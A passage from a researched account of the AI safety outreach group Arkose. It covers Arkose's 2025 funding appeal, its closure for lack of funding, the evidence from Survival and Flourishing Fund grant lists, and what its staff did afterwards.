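Arkose also recognized that its model might fall below funders' bar even if the staff carried it out well, because the model relied on people doing so much after a single call. Arkose could respond with the survey results and a promise to improve the calls and find better ways to track long-term outcomes. The tracking had little time to help, because anyone who had a call after December 2024 would be due for the six-month survey only as the money ran out. A funder who doubted the first 12 responses therefore could not expect many more before deciding.

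Finally, the field might not be short of researchers. Arkose thought it plausible that AI safety lacked highly talented researchers much more than researchers in general, in which case contacting senior people would still make sense. Experienced machine learning researchers would also be better placed than junior ones to compete for the few jobs available. Arkose admitted that even its fallback of concentrating on academics would be hard without dedicated funding.

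This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the value of a successful call. If ten good people already want a job, an eleventh who gets it adds only the difference between their work and that of the person who would otherwise have been hired. A professor who starts a safety project in an existing lab doesn't displace anyone, so the fallback plan may have been stronger than the main one. By May, Arkose was expressing less doubt, and in its public appeal it described the field as "significantly talent-constrained", especially for people with both strong machine learning credentials and a deep understanding of existential risk.

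### The appeal of May 2025

Arkose published that appeal on the EA Forum around early May 2025, under the title "Arkose is closing". A reader commented that they had taken this to mean the decision was final, and Arkose changed the title to "Arkose may be closing, but you can help". Arkose warned that it would have to wind down within weeks without immediate support. It wrote that several funders had said it was just short of their funding bar.

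Arkose needed $200,000 on top of its remaining money to keep running for a year. It asked small donors to email Brook with the amount they could give, and promised to collect the money only if the offers added up to enough.

A reader named Neel suggested Manifund, which makes donating easier and refunds donors if a project misses its funding minimum. Arkose had already used the site that winter, and it posted a second project there. Another reader asked why the appeal was not on LessWrong, and Arkose cross-posted it on 8 May. The discussion under the EA Forum post consisted only of three suggestions and Arkose's thanks for them, and nobody there asked about the evidence or offered money.

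At $25,000 a month, the $200,000 target would last only eight months, so Arkose must have been counting on about four months of its own money to reach a year. It may have cut its costs or received some money over the winter. It may also have planned to close while it could still pay for an orderly end, which would explain why it spoke of weeks.

Arkose's forecast of calls was also hard to reconcile with what it had told donors before. It wrote on the second Manifund page that $200,000 would pay for a year "at our current size", with 300 to 800 more calls. In its winter request, the upper figure had depended on hiring a second caller.

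The Manifund page shows one offer, from a donor interested in pledging $8,000, or 4% of the target, if Arkose came close to its funding bar. An offer with that condition did little to help Arkose get close. Manifund's refund rule protected donors from paying for an organization that closed anyway, but it gave them little reason to go first. The page's longest discussion was with Carmen Csilla Medina, whose work at the Condor Initiative made her interested in Arkose's reach outside the main AI safety hubs. Arkose later noted on the page that it was no longer requesting funding.

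### The closure and its reasons

On 23 June 2025, Arkose announced its closure on the EA Forum, under the title it had dropped in May. It gave lack of funding as the reason. Over the previous year it had applied to all the major funders interested in AI safety field-building and several minor ones. It did not name them, but Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund would both fit. Arkose chose to close rather than try to redesign its work to suit funders, because it had little time left and "little to no feedback" to go on.

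In May, Arkose wrote that several funders considered it close to their bar for funding. In June, when a reader asked why funders had not been interested, it replied that it had received very little feedback and often none at all. Both statements can be true, since some funders may have told Arkose that it narrowly missed without explaining what would have changed their decision, and others may have rejected it without comment. But funders may also have said "close" to be kind, and Arkose had a reason to repeat it while raising money. No funder has publicly confirmed that Arkose was close to being funded.

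The only outside check comes from the lists published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), which covers a round in the second half of 2024 with Jaan Tallinn as the only donor, does not list Arkose. SFF awards speculation grants to some applicants before a round is complete, and in 2024 these grants guaranteed that the recommenders could evaluate the application. Arkose's $10,000 was probably a speculation grant, in which case the recommenders had a chance to recommend more and did not.

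SFF expected to distribute $19.86 million that year, well above its estimate of $5 million to $15 million, and its recommendations went as low as $5,000. They included field-building grants of $639,000 for MATS and $47,000 for aisafety.info, where Brook had once worked. The procedure was much the same as in 2023, and there were now twelve recommenders whose enthusiasm could have won Arkose a grant. The announcement does not name Arkose. It lists only "most" of the recommendations, so a grant is not completely ruled out, but Arkose never reported one.

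Such a list would omit both an applicant that narrowly missed and one that nobody liked. The next year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) named organizations that would have received more if the budget had been $5 million or $15 million larger. Arkose is not there, nor is it in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which covers $34.33 million in recommendations. But Arkose closed in the middle of that year and may have withdrawn or never applied, so its absence from the 2025 lists is weak evidence about how close it had come to being funded.

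Brook, replying for Arkose, suggested that funders might have worried that poor outreach could put senior people off AI safety. She called this "just a guess" and expected that several factors were involved. The guess is plausible, since Gates had long had the same worry, but the risk was just as obvious in 2023, when SFF gave Arkose its large grant. By late 2024 funders could also see a falling response rate and very few results from the six-month survey, and doubts about those seem at least as likely an explanation.

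The few readers who commented on the closure were sympathetic. One thought that no other organization filled Arkose's niche and that the data they had seen suggested it was doing a good job. They accepted that funders have good reasons not to explain every rejection, but regretted that outsiders could learn so little from this one. Another called Arkose promising and neglected. Arkose remained enthusiastic about this kind of outreach but warned of its risks, and Brook offered to talk to anyone who wanted to start a similar project.

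### After Arkose

Arkose said that its lists of papers and opportunities and its database of researchers would stay online, with less frequent updates. A copy of the website is on Brook's GitHub page. It still includes the testimonials and the offers of free 30-minute calls and a newsletter, even though Arkose has closed. The list of papers may remain useful for some time as an introduction, but lists of jobs, grants and professors who are hiring go out of date much faster.

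Brook does not seem to have announced a new job. Her personal page still lists her as Arkose's executive director, but it may be out of date.

Gates continued to work with researchers for a while as head of content at FAR.AI, planning the content of its events and developing specialized workshops with partner organizations. In January 2026, Gates founded Humans in Control, which organizes grassroots support across party lines for government action on AI. The group expects AI to bring substantial benefits but does not think companies' voluntary safeguards will be enough for the most serious risks. It wants international coordination to prevent any company or country from building systems that people cannot reliably control.

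This was a large change of audience for Gates, who had spent four years trying to interest machine learning researchers in safety. Gates led the new group only briefly. On 10 August 2026, Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign group 350.org, took over as executive director because he had much more experience of grassroots organizing. Gates agreed to support the group while looking for a more suitable role. Gates had also handed Arkose to a successor about a year after its first grant.

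As of late 2026, no organization appears to have taken over Arkose's combination of cold emails and individual calls. Funders continued to support other kinds of field-building. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000 for MATS, $200,000 for AI Safety Camp and $919,000 for FAR.AI, though most of FAR.AI's amount was a pledge to match other donations. FAR.AI's events may reach some of the established researchers Arkose wanted to meet, but a professor who has never thought about AI safety is unlikely to apply to MATS.
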